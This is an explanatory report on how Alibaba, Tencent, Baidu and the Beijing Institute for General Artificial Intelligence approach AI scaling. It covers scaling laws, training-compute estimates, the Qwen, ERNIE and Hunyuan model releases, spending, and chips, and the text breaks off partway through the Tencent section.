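# Scaling and its alternatives at Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

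## What scaling means, and the four organisations

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving systems mainly by training larger models on more data with more computing power. Most companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work this way, including three of China's largest internet firms, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a state-backed research institute that often appears beside them in accounts of Chinese AI, but it does not work this way.

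Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its running summary *AI scaling* that more computing power, electricity and data have consistently improved performance. By its count, the computing used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, a rate that compounds to nearly three million-fold over a decade. Most of that growth came from developers spending more money, and some of the rest came from better hardware.

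### Training a language model

A large language model is a neural network made of many layers of simple numerical units, joined by connections of differing strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, and current models have billions or trillions of them. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

In pre-training, the first stage, the network receives passages of text and predicts each next token. A training algorithm compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Developers call the average error the loss. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2); at a probability of one tenth, it is about 2.3. The loss never reaches zero, because text is not fully predictable.

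Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it usable. Developers may train the model to imitate good example answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics with a 14-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. In each round the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, which is more than 8,000 attempts.

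### Scaling laws

The belief that larger training runs pay off rests on measurement. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as they increased any one of model size, data and compute, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. For model size the law reads

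L(N) ≈ (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. For training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, the exponent is smaller still, about 0.05. On that curve, halving the loss through compute alone takes 2^20 times as much, roughly a million-fold.

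Further gains from scaling are expensive but predictable, so a developer can run small experiments and forecast the loss that a much larger run will reach. The developer cannot tell from this forecast which skills a model will have at a given loss, or how valuable those skills will be.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed budget. They concluded that most extra compute should go into a bigger model and little into more text, advice that, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, led to very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned it. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the results in three ways, one of which was the formula

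L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of text. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little training. Minimising the sum for a fixed amount of compute showed that model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate as compute increases, and the other two methods agreed. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues would make each a little over three times larger.

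They then tested the prediction. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. Part of the earlier error arose because Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed training schedule for every run and read off results partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have if planned as short runs.

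Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but it is optimal only for training compute. A smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it, so a company with many users has good reason to train a small model on more tokens than the rule advises.

### Scaling after pre-training

For several years "scaling" meant pre-training, but the term now covers more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used, rather than from larger models alone.

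Reinforcement learning at first used little compute compared with pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 100,000 hours of chip time on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. They also report that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3.

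Khatri and colleagues then looked for a scaling law of this stage and found one of a different shape. The share of problems that a model solves rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens towards a ceiling:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely forecast the result at 100,000 hours. The ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, a gap that more compute would not have closed.

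These curves seem less reliable than the ones for pre-training. Cheng and colleagues found that the accuracy of their forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and the kind of test. Training on mathematics always improved mathematics but made some other abilities worse. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training, although about one answer in eight followed a strategy absent from the base model's samples. Reinforcement learning seems to change how often a model uses its existing methods at least as much as it adds new ones.

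Scaling compute at the time of use is simpler. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and longer working tends to produce better answers in mathematics, coding and science. Each extra token takes compute, so a company can improve a model's performance after training, but it must use the extra compute again for every question.

### Mixture of experts, and how to estimate training compute

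News reports tend to rank models by their number of parameters. That was reasonable for dense models such as Gopher, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, which splits parts of the network into many parallel blocks, called experts, and uses a small routing component to send each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for any one token are called the active parameters. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

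A model's total number of parameters can be far larger than the number it uses on any one query. ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu released in its final form in January 2026, has around 2.4 trillion parameters according to The Decoder, a technology news site, but uses less than 3% of them on any query, or fewer than about 72 billion. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang et al., 2026) describes it only as a trillion-parameter model.

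A better measure is training compute, and a short rule gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter, which brings the total to six. Researchers count these operations in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies the same rule to mixture-of-experts models by counting only the active experts.

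ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, whose weights Baidu published in early November 2026, makes a good worked example because Baidu disclosed what the rule needs. The model has 280 billion parameters in total, 14 billion of them active, and Baidu pre-trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). So:

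6 × (14 × 10^9) × (33.5 × 10^12) ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Using the total count instead would give 5.6 × 10^25, twenty times too much. Hoffmann and colleagues give the sizes and token counts of the older models in the table, and the last column gives the rule's result for each.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
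| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 280 billion | 14 billion | 33.5 trillion | 2.8 × 10^24 |

Gopher and Baidu's model have the same number of parameters. Baidu's took more than five times the compute to train, yet each token costs about a twentieth as much. Baidu also went far past the Chinchilla ratio, with about 120 tokens for each parameter, or some 2,400 for each active one. (Hoffmann and colleagues derived the ratio from dense models, so it carries over only loosely.)

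The estimate is rough. For Gopher, the rule gives a figure about 13% below the 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP that Hoffmann and colleagues report. It also omits the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones in a long text, which Kaplan and colleagues could neglect because their passages ran to only 1,024 tokens. Baidu trained on passages of up to 128,000 tokens. However, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B* that most of the model's layers work on a compressed version of the text, which reduces the omitted computation. Epoch AI gives even its most confident estimates a margin of a factor of three either way.

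More important is what the rule leaves out altogether:

- Post-training. Baidu published these weights as they stood at the end of pre-training, and said that a post-trained version would follow.
- Experiments. The study by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours in all, while its largest single run took 100,000.
- Failed and abandoned runs, which never appear in a published token count.
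- Preparing the data. According to IT之家, Baidu used models to filter web pages and included synthetic material in its long-document data.

The figure also excludes the compute needed to run the model after training. Producing a token requires only a forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter, or about 28 billion operations for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would therefore use as much compute as the whole pre-training run in about a hundred days. Training and serving compete for the same chips, so US export controls on advanced chips affect both.

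### The four organisations

Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group based in Hangzhou. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and it pays for its AI work mainly out of its own businesses. It builds the Qwen models, many of which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so university groups such as Cheng and colleagues can experiment on them. Alibaba's cloud arm sells access to the models and to the computers that run them.

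Tencent, based in Shenzhen, owns the messaging app WeChat and one of the world's largest video-game businesses. It is also a listed company, and income from games, advertising and payments funds its research. Its language models are called Hunyuan, shortened to Hy in recent versions. When Baidu published test results for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, it compared the model with three rivals, including Tencent's base model Hy3-preview.

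Baidu, a listed company based in Beijing, runs China's best-known search engine and earns much of its money from advertising. It has built the ERNIE models (Wenxin in Chinese) since 2019, and it also runs a cloud business and a driverless-taxi service.

Unlike the three companies, BIGAI is a research institute, founded in Beijing in 2020 with state backing. Its director, Zhu Songchun, was previously a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University counted about 30 top scientists from leading US and British universities among its recruits. The institute openly pursues artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Zhu told senior state bodies that the project matters as much as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

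CSET stresses that BIGAI chose a path other than large language models. It describes this path as "small data, big task", meaning systems that learn many tasks from few examples. The approach draws on research into the brain and cognition. BIGAI chose it because of its view of what intelligence is, not because of a shortage of chips.

Readers easily confuse BIGAI with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), another government-funded research body in Beijing. BAAI scaled early. In 2021 it presented four models under the name Wu Dao as competition for GPT-3, according to *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the newsletter *The Batch*. That June it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which it said had 1.75 trillion parameters, slightly more than the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch Transformer, the first published model to pass a trillion. Both were mixtures of experts, so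 they did not use most of those parameters on any given token.

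## Alibaba: larger models as the road to superintelligence

On 24 September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's annual Apsara cloud conference in Hangzhou that AI would surpass human intelligence and that Alibaba was building data centres to help bring this about. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2025) called his speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people and can improve itself.

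### Eddie Wu's argument

According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu said that artificial general intelligence "now appears inevitable" but would be only a beginning. He expected AI to advance to superintelligence and described the path in three stages.

During the "emergence of intelligence", AI learns from people. The internet had digitized most recorded human knowledge, and models trained on it learned to converse, then to reason in several steps. By 2025 they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

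Wu placed the present in a stage of "autonomous action", in which models work as agents that break a goal into steps and use software tools to carry them out. He considered coding ability essential to this stage, because an agent that can program can in theory take on problems of any complexity.

In the last stage, "self-iteration", AI improves itself. Wu named two conditions for it. First, models would need raw data from the physical world, whereas today they mostly have human summaries of it. His example was a car company that plans next year's car from customer surveys. He thought an AI with access to all the underlying data on the vehicle could design a far better one. Second, models would have to learn continuously from the results of their own actions, and eventually build their own training systems and redesign their own architecture.

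Wu expected large models to replace today's operating systems and people to program them in ordinary language. Each person might have dozens or hundreds of agents working around the clock, the equivalent of 100 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing). He thought only five or six cloud platforms in the world could supply that much computing, and he wanted Alibaba to be one of them.

Even without superintelligence, Alibaba will need the data-centre capacity if companies make heavy use of the current kind of agents. Wu set no model size in the speech, and his two conditions for self-improvement concern data and learning methods. The Qwen team did tie the programme to scaling in the technical sense, writing in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* that it saw longer inputs and higher total parameter counts as the "two major trends" in large models.

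Future demand for computing is the main uncertainty. Wu said in 2025 that token use was doubling every two to three months, a rate of 16-fold to 64-fold a year. At the September 2026 conference he estimated that machines do less than 3% as much "thinking" as humans. He imagined them reaching 1,000 times human capacity, an increase of more than 33,000-fold, but gave no date. Demand for chips should grow more slowly than demand for tokens, since Alibaba keeps reducing the computing needed per token.

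### What Alibaba has pledged and spent

In February 2025 Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. In a speech that September, Wu promised more (Zhang, 2025) and forecast that Alibaba Cloud's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. A year later, Alibaba (2026) turned this forecast into a target of more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors.

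Spread evenly, the 380 billion yuan comes to about 32 billion a quarter. In November 2025 Alibaba put its AI and cloud capital expenditure over the previous four quarters at about 120 billion, close to that pace. It has since gone well beyond it. Capital expenditure in the quarter to September 2026 was 50.48 billion yuan, 60% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. (That total may include some spending outside AI, so the comparison is approximate.)

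Alibaba's latest earnings statement, published on 19 November (Alibaba, 2026), gives some support to Wu's view of demand. Revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% to 61 billion yuan, and sales of AI products at least doubled year on year for the thirteenth quarter running. The cloud business had an operating margin of 14.5% on the company's preferred measure, which works out at a profit of just under 9 billion yuan.

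Alibaba invested more than five times that amount in the same three months. Its operations brought in 15.7 billion yuan in cash, less than a third of its capital expenditure, and after investment it had a net outflow of 34.5 billion yuan. Reported profit more than tripled, but mostly because of gains on investments. Alibaba held 488 billion yuan in cash and similar assets, enough to cover outflows at that rate for about three and a half years. It also raised about $10 billion by selling shares in August, after Wu said spending would exceed the original plan.

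Investors have become less patient, and Alibaba's shares had lost about 40% of their value in 2026 by the time of the results. In November 2025, Wu dismissed talk of an AI bubble and Alibaba was considering "aggressive" investment, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. A year later, the company's chief financial officer, Toby Xu, promised "disciplined" investment and a return to positive cash flow. Customers clearly want computing capacity, but they do not yet pay enough to cover the cost of building it.

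### From Qwen3-Max to Qwen4

The Qwen models show what Alibaba actually scaled, which changed from one release to the next.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | over 1 trillion | – | closed |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | open |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | open, custom licence |
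| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125 billion, plus 51 billion in lookup tables | 6 billion | open |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | closed |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | open |

Alibaba built Qwen3-Max by scaling in the classic sense. It kept the design of the earlier Qwen3 models, increased the size to more than a trillion parameters and trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. A reasoning version also used extra compute on each question to work out several solutions and choose the best. It got full marks on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

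Five months later Alibaba reported that the base version of Qwen3.5 matched that of Qwen3-Max with well under half the parameters. It attributed this to more and better-filtered data and a more efficient design. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* attributed the gains after pre-training to "extensive scaling of virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive".

RL stands for reinforcement learning. An environment is a setting in which the model acts and a program scores the outcome, such as a code repository with tests to pass or a simulated customer-service desk with a database. The Qwen team added more kinds of environment and made them harder, and says it avoided training towards particular benchmarks.

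This takes a lot of compute, because an agent may need many steps for a single attempt. Some chips run the model to produce attempts while others use the scores to adjust its parameters, and in a simple system each group waits for the other. Alibaba separated the two so that both could keep working. Some attempts then come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, so the system limits how outdated a copy may be. Alibaba reported that the changes together made this training three to five times faster.

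Its benchmark table fits the explanation. Qwen3.5 scored 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 22.5 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Max. On Tool Decathlon, a test of using many software tools, the score rose from 18.8 to 38.3. On the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it slipped from 93.3 to 91.3. So the gains came where Alibaba had added environments. Reinforcement learning was probably not the only cause, though, since the base model already scored 43.3 on software repair, against 31.8 for its smaller Qwen3 predecessor.

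### Cutting the cost of long inputs

Agents also need long inputs, because an agent's record of its own work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In a standard model, a step called attention compares every token with every earlier one. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a text eight times as long needs 64 times as many.

Qwen3.5 replaced attention in about three of every four layers with a mechanism called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory of fixed size. Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), all of the Qwen team, set out the mathematics in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. For each token the layer computes a key k, which marks what the information is about, and a value v, which is the information itself. It then updates its memory, a grid of numbers S, in three steps:

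S′ = α S (fade the old memory a little)

e = v − S′ᵀk (find what the memory gets wrong about this key)

S_new = S′ + β k eᵀ (write in only the correction)

The model sets α and β separately for each token. Because it writes only the correction, repeated information updates an existing entry instead of accumulating. Later tokens read from S without going back over the text, so the computation per token does not grow with the text's length. A fixed-size memory cannot hold every earlier token exactly, so every fourth layer keeps full attention.

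Alibaba reported that Qwen3.5 generated text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max with 32,000 tokens of input, and 19 times as fast with 256,000. Part of this gain comes from having fewer active parameters. But the older Qwen3-235B, which is also much smaller than Qwen3-Max, was 2.5 times as fast as Qwen3-Max at the shorter length and 2.6 times as fast at the longer one. The growth in Qwen3.5's advantage with longer input therefore very likely comes from its new attention design.

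The saving did not obviously reduce quality. Qiu and colleagues trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model on 480 billion tokens each, a small run by current standards. The hybrid beat full attention on eight of nine tests, with an average of 53.8 against 49.9.

LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes the model of that name as a preview of the Qwen4 design. The model's remaining full-attention layers now divide earlier text into small blocks, score each block for relevance with a quick calculation, and apply attention only to the highest-scoring ones. With a million tokens of input, this made the attention step 7.6 times faster for reading input and 4.9 times faster for writing output. The whole model will have sped up by less, since attention is only part of the computation.

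### Qwen3.8-Max: wins and losses

Qwen3.8-Max, launched on 3 August 2026, was the largest jump in size. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, about six times Qwen3.5's 397 billion, although SiliconANGLE (2026) put the ratio at about seven. Active parameters rose by a similar factor, from 17 billion to 95 billion. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, Alibaba built the model from Qwen3.5 and again stressed reinforcement learning for agent work, but did not disclose its training data or methods.

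Alibaba published its own comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. MindStudio and Labellerr's *Qwen3.8 Max vs GPT-5.6 Sol & Kimi K3* reproduced these scores:

| Test | Skill | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 | command-line work | 86.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| OSWorld-Verified | operating a desktop computer | 86.1 | about 85.0 | 83.2 |
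| PaperBench | work on research papers | 93.0 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| IFBench | following instructions | 82.8 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | software engineering | 67.7 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | software engineering | 56.6 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE | software engineering | 73.5 | 88.8 | – |

Qwen3.8-Max beat Claude Fable 5 by only one or two points on TerminalBench and OSWorld, and by more on PaperBench and especially on instruction following. It trailed Fable 5 by 12 to 15 points on all three software engineering tests, although it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro and improved greatly on Qwen3.7-Max, which had scored only 21.6 on DeepSWE. Alibaba picked the tests and settings itself, which gave it some room to make its model look better, but it did publish several results where the model clearly lost.

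Scores like these also change over time. Alibaba's November launch charts for Qwen4-Max, as given in TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), show Qwen3.8-Max at 69.3 on DeepSWE 1.1, nearly 13 points higher than in August. Alibaba had updated the model in between, and it ran the November tests at the highest reasoning setting. Either could explain the difference without a larger model.

### Qwen4 and the first steps to self-improvement

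Part of that update came from an experiment close to Wu's third stage. Alibaba had Qwen3.8-Max work on its own training for a month without human operators. The model designed the process, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors through 33 cycles. Alibaba reported that the model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. (*The Batch* had reported a score of 58 in August, so Artificial Analysis had probably changed its scale.) In a separate run of over 60 hours, the model redesigned part of a chip and reduced its area by 42%.

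These are real results from automated research, but self-improvement in Wu's sense would also require each round to make the next one faster or more productive, which a single gain of five points cannot show.

Qwen4-Max, the largest Qwen4 model so far, came out on 16 November 2026. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that it has the same 2.4 trillion parameters as its predecessor but only 71 billion active, a quarter fewer. Hardwareluxx's *Qwen4-Max* gives its score on Work360, Alibaba's own test across 721 professional fields, as 52.69, against 47.74 for Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba said the model used 35% fewer tokens and the average task cost about 60% less. It scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, barely ahead of three rivals that scored between 74.2 and 75.5, and ranked sixth on the independent leaderboard Code Arena.

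Alibaba used this generation's efficiency gains to lower cost and kept the model the same size. It is unknown whether Alibaba also trained Qwen4-Max with more compute, because estimating this requires the number of training tokens, and the company published no technical report with the model. Alibaba plans to increase model size again soon, to 5 to 10 trillion parameters for Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, two to four times the current number.

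### When a smaller model wins

One of Alibaba's own releases seems to undercut this plan. Qwen3.6-27B, which came out between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, has 27 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports that, by Alibaba's account, it beat the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on nearly every coding test. It scored 77.2 against Qwen3.5's 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 59.3 against 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

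The smaller model is dense, so it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion. Although the smaller model has fewer parameters in total, it is better at coding and needs over 50% more arithmetic per token.

The result is much weaker evidence against scaling, because Alibaba trained these two models at different times with different methods. The Decoder added that efficient Chinese models may also benefit from work done at Western labs. Coding is also the kind of skill that post-training improves most readily, because a program can check the answers. The results look different for knowledge. Qiu and colleagues compared the base versions, before any post-training, of a later 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.7-Plus. The small model trailed on 11 of 14 tests and scored 60.5 against 74.4 on a test of competition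 mathematics.

A fairer comparison takes two models from the same generation. In August 2026 the Artificial Analysis index gave Qwen3.8-Max a score of 58 and Qwen3.8-27B a score of 52 (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The larger model gained those six points with 3.5 times the active parameters and almost 90 times the total, which is roughly what the scaling laws predict. A developer who wants a good coding assistant on a single machine will choose the smaller model, but a company aiming at superintelligence needs the best model it can train.

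Better design can improve performance at any given level of training compute. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 6 billion active parameters, beat the base version of Qwen3.7-Plus on 8 of 14 tests and was never more than 2.6 points behind. It used about a third of the active parameters and a third of the training tokens, and so took roughly a ninth of the training compute. Part of the gain came from better settings. Recalculating the size of each training step raised a test model's average score from 56.4 to 60.6 with no extra tokens.

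The team's work on lookup tables also showed that lower loss does not always mean better test scores. The tables store extra information for short sequences of tokens in ordinary computer memory, adding billions of parameters with almost no extra arithmetic. As the team made them four times larger, the loss kept falling, from 1.541 to 1.526. Chinese-language scores improved, but scores in mathematics, reasoning and most other subjects stayed level or fell.

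### Open and closed weights

In his 2025 speech, Wu called openness a strategic choice. He hoped Qwen would become the Android of the AI era, with developers everywhere building on it as phone makers build on Google's operating system. By then Alibaba had released more than 300 models, which users had downloaded over 600 million times and used to make about 170,000 variants.

On the same day, Alibaba announced Qwen3-Max and kept its weights closed. Since then it has consistently opened its smaller models but only some of its largest. It released Qwen3.5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and Qwen3.8-Max under a custom licence, while Qwen4-Max is available only through Alibaba's services. On 4 December 2026 Alibaba opened the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B, again under Apache 2.0, as reported in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

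Alibaba has commercial reasons both to release its models openly and to keep them closed. Free models attract developers who may later rent Alibaba's computers. But any cloud company with enough chips can host an open flagship and undercut Alibaba on price, which matters more as AI brings in a larger share of Alibaba's income. In the first quarter of 2026, AI products made up 30% of its cloud revenue from outside customers, according to a company filing.

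### Alibaba's own chips

Alibaba designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head, and its pursuit of larger models depends on them more each year as US export controls limit what it can buy from Nvidia. Reuters reported in 2025 that Alibaba had used its own chips to train smaller models since early that year. T-Head was reportedly supplying about 72% of the Chinese-made AI chips for a China Unicom data centre then under construction in Qinghai.

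The newest design, the Zhenwu V900, came out alongside the 20-gigawatt target in September 2026. Alibaba says it is the most powerful AI chip in China, with three times the performance of the M890 it launched in May. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026) lists 216 gigabytes of memory and a chip-to-chip link of 1,200 gigabytes a second, and reports that a single cluster could hold up to 500,000 V900s.

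The links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit in one chip's memory. The V900 can work with numbers stored in four bits, or half a byte. Even in that compact form, a model of 2.4 trillion parameters takes up 1,200 gigabytes and needs at least six chips to hold it, and a model of 10 trillion would need at least 24. Those chips have to exchange results constantly for every token they produce, so slow links would leave them idle.

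Mass production of the V900 is due to start in the first quarter of 2027, so it cannot have played a significant part in training Qwen4-Max. Its claimed performance will only be properly tested with later models.

### Lin Junyang's estimate

Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen team, was less confident than Wu. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading US labs within three to five years at 20% or less. His main reason was compute. He said US companies had far more of it and could devote a great deal to research on the next generation, while Chinese teams used most of theirs to serve existing customers.

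This is a particular problem for Wu's plan, because the demand for tokens that justifies Alibaba's data centres also takes up chips that the Qwen team needs for experiments, at least until the new capacity arrives. Lin announced in March 2026 that he was leaving. By September, Liu Dayiheng headed the language-model project and presented the plan for Qwen 5, according to JawaPos' *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026).

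## Tencent: catching up by spending and hiring

Tencent opened its first large language model, Hunyuan, to business customers in September 2023, when Alibaba and Baidu already had chatbots on the market. In the third quarter of 2025, its capital expenditure was still only about two-fifths of Alibaba's, at 13.0 billion yuan. By the same quarter of 2026, it had risen to 81.4 billion yuan, about 60% more than Alibaba's. By then Tencent had also put a new scientist in charge of its models and rebuilt the systems that train them.

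Tencent argues that a latecomer can catch up if it already has the money and the users. In its annual results for 2025, the company wrote that its core businesses generate the cash to recruit top researchers and upgrade its AI infrastructure. WeChat (Weixin in mainland China) has 1.45 billion monthly users, so any improvement in Tencent's models can reach many people at once.

### Rebuilding the team

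The first Hunyuan model was not small for its time. Quartz's *Tencent's ChatGPT clone has a linguistic leg up on ChatGPT* (2023) put it at 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, which matches the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. Tencent's executives have since blamed problems other than size. Tang Daosheng, who runs the cloud business, said in June 2026 that much of Tencent's training data had been of poor quality, according to GMT8 Press (2026). Pony Ma, Tencent's founder and chief executive, compared the company's earlier AI efforts to a ship full of leaks, and added in the AFP report on Boursorama (2026) that he still hoped it could sail faster.

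Tencent began overhauling its AI work in late 2025. On 17 December it appointed Yao Shunyu, a 28-year-old researcher from OpenAI, as chief AI scientist, reporting directly to the company's president, Martin Lau (Caixin, *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI*, 2026). It also created separate departments for AI infrastructure, AI data and data computing (Pandaily, *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push*, 2025).

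In March 2026 Tencent hired several senior people from Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. They included Huang Qi, who had led a training infrastructure team, and Yuan Yufeng, who had led a reinforcement learning team, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent has recruited several key employees from ByteDance Seed* (2026). The same month Tencent broke up its AI Lab, founded in 2016, and moved some of its staff to Yao's team, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). In July it merged the Hunyuan departments for language models and multimodal models (those that also handle images, sound or video) and put Yao in charge of the combined department.

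### Yao Shunyu on where progress will come from

Yao became known for his work on agents. He helped create ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and SWE-bench, a benchmark many labs use to compare their coding models. At OpenAI he contributed to two agents, Deep Research and Operator.

In *The Second Half*, an essay from April 2025, Yao argued that reinforcement learning had finally begun to generalise, and that a single recipe now worked for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and operating a computer with mouse and keyboard. He wrote that most researchers would have laughed at this idea a year earlier. He concluded that the field would shift from solving problems to defining them, and that "evaluation becomes more important than training".

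Yao distrusted the existing tests because AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on bar exams, with little visible effect on economic output. He called this the utility problem, and suspected the simple reason was that the tests differ from real work in basic ways.

If he is right, a company with many products has an advantage over a specialist lab, because its users constantly bring it real tasks. But Yao still wants larger training runs as well as better targets for them. When Tencent (2026) launched a preview of its Hy3 model in April, he said the company was "continuously expanding the scale" of both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

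### Hy3 and Hy4

According to Tencent (2026), the company began rebuilding its training infrastructure in late January 2026 and finished a model, Hy3, less than six months later. Four months after that, it had a model 2.6 times the size of Hy3.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Longest input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview | April 2026 | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 |
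| Hy3 | July 2026 | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 |
| Hy4 preview | August 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion | 1 million |
| Hy4 | November 2026 | 770 billion | – | – |
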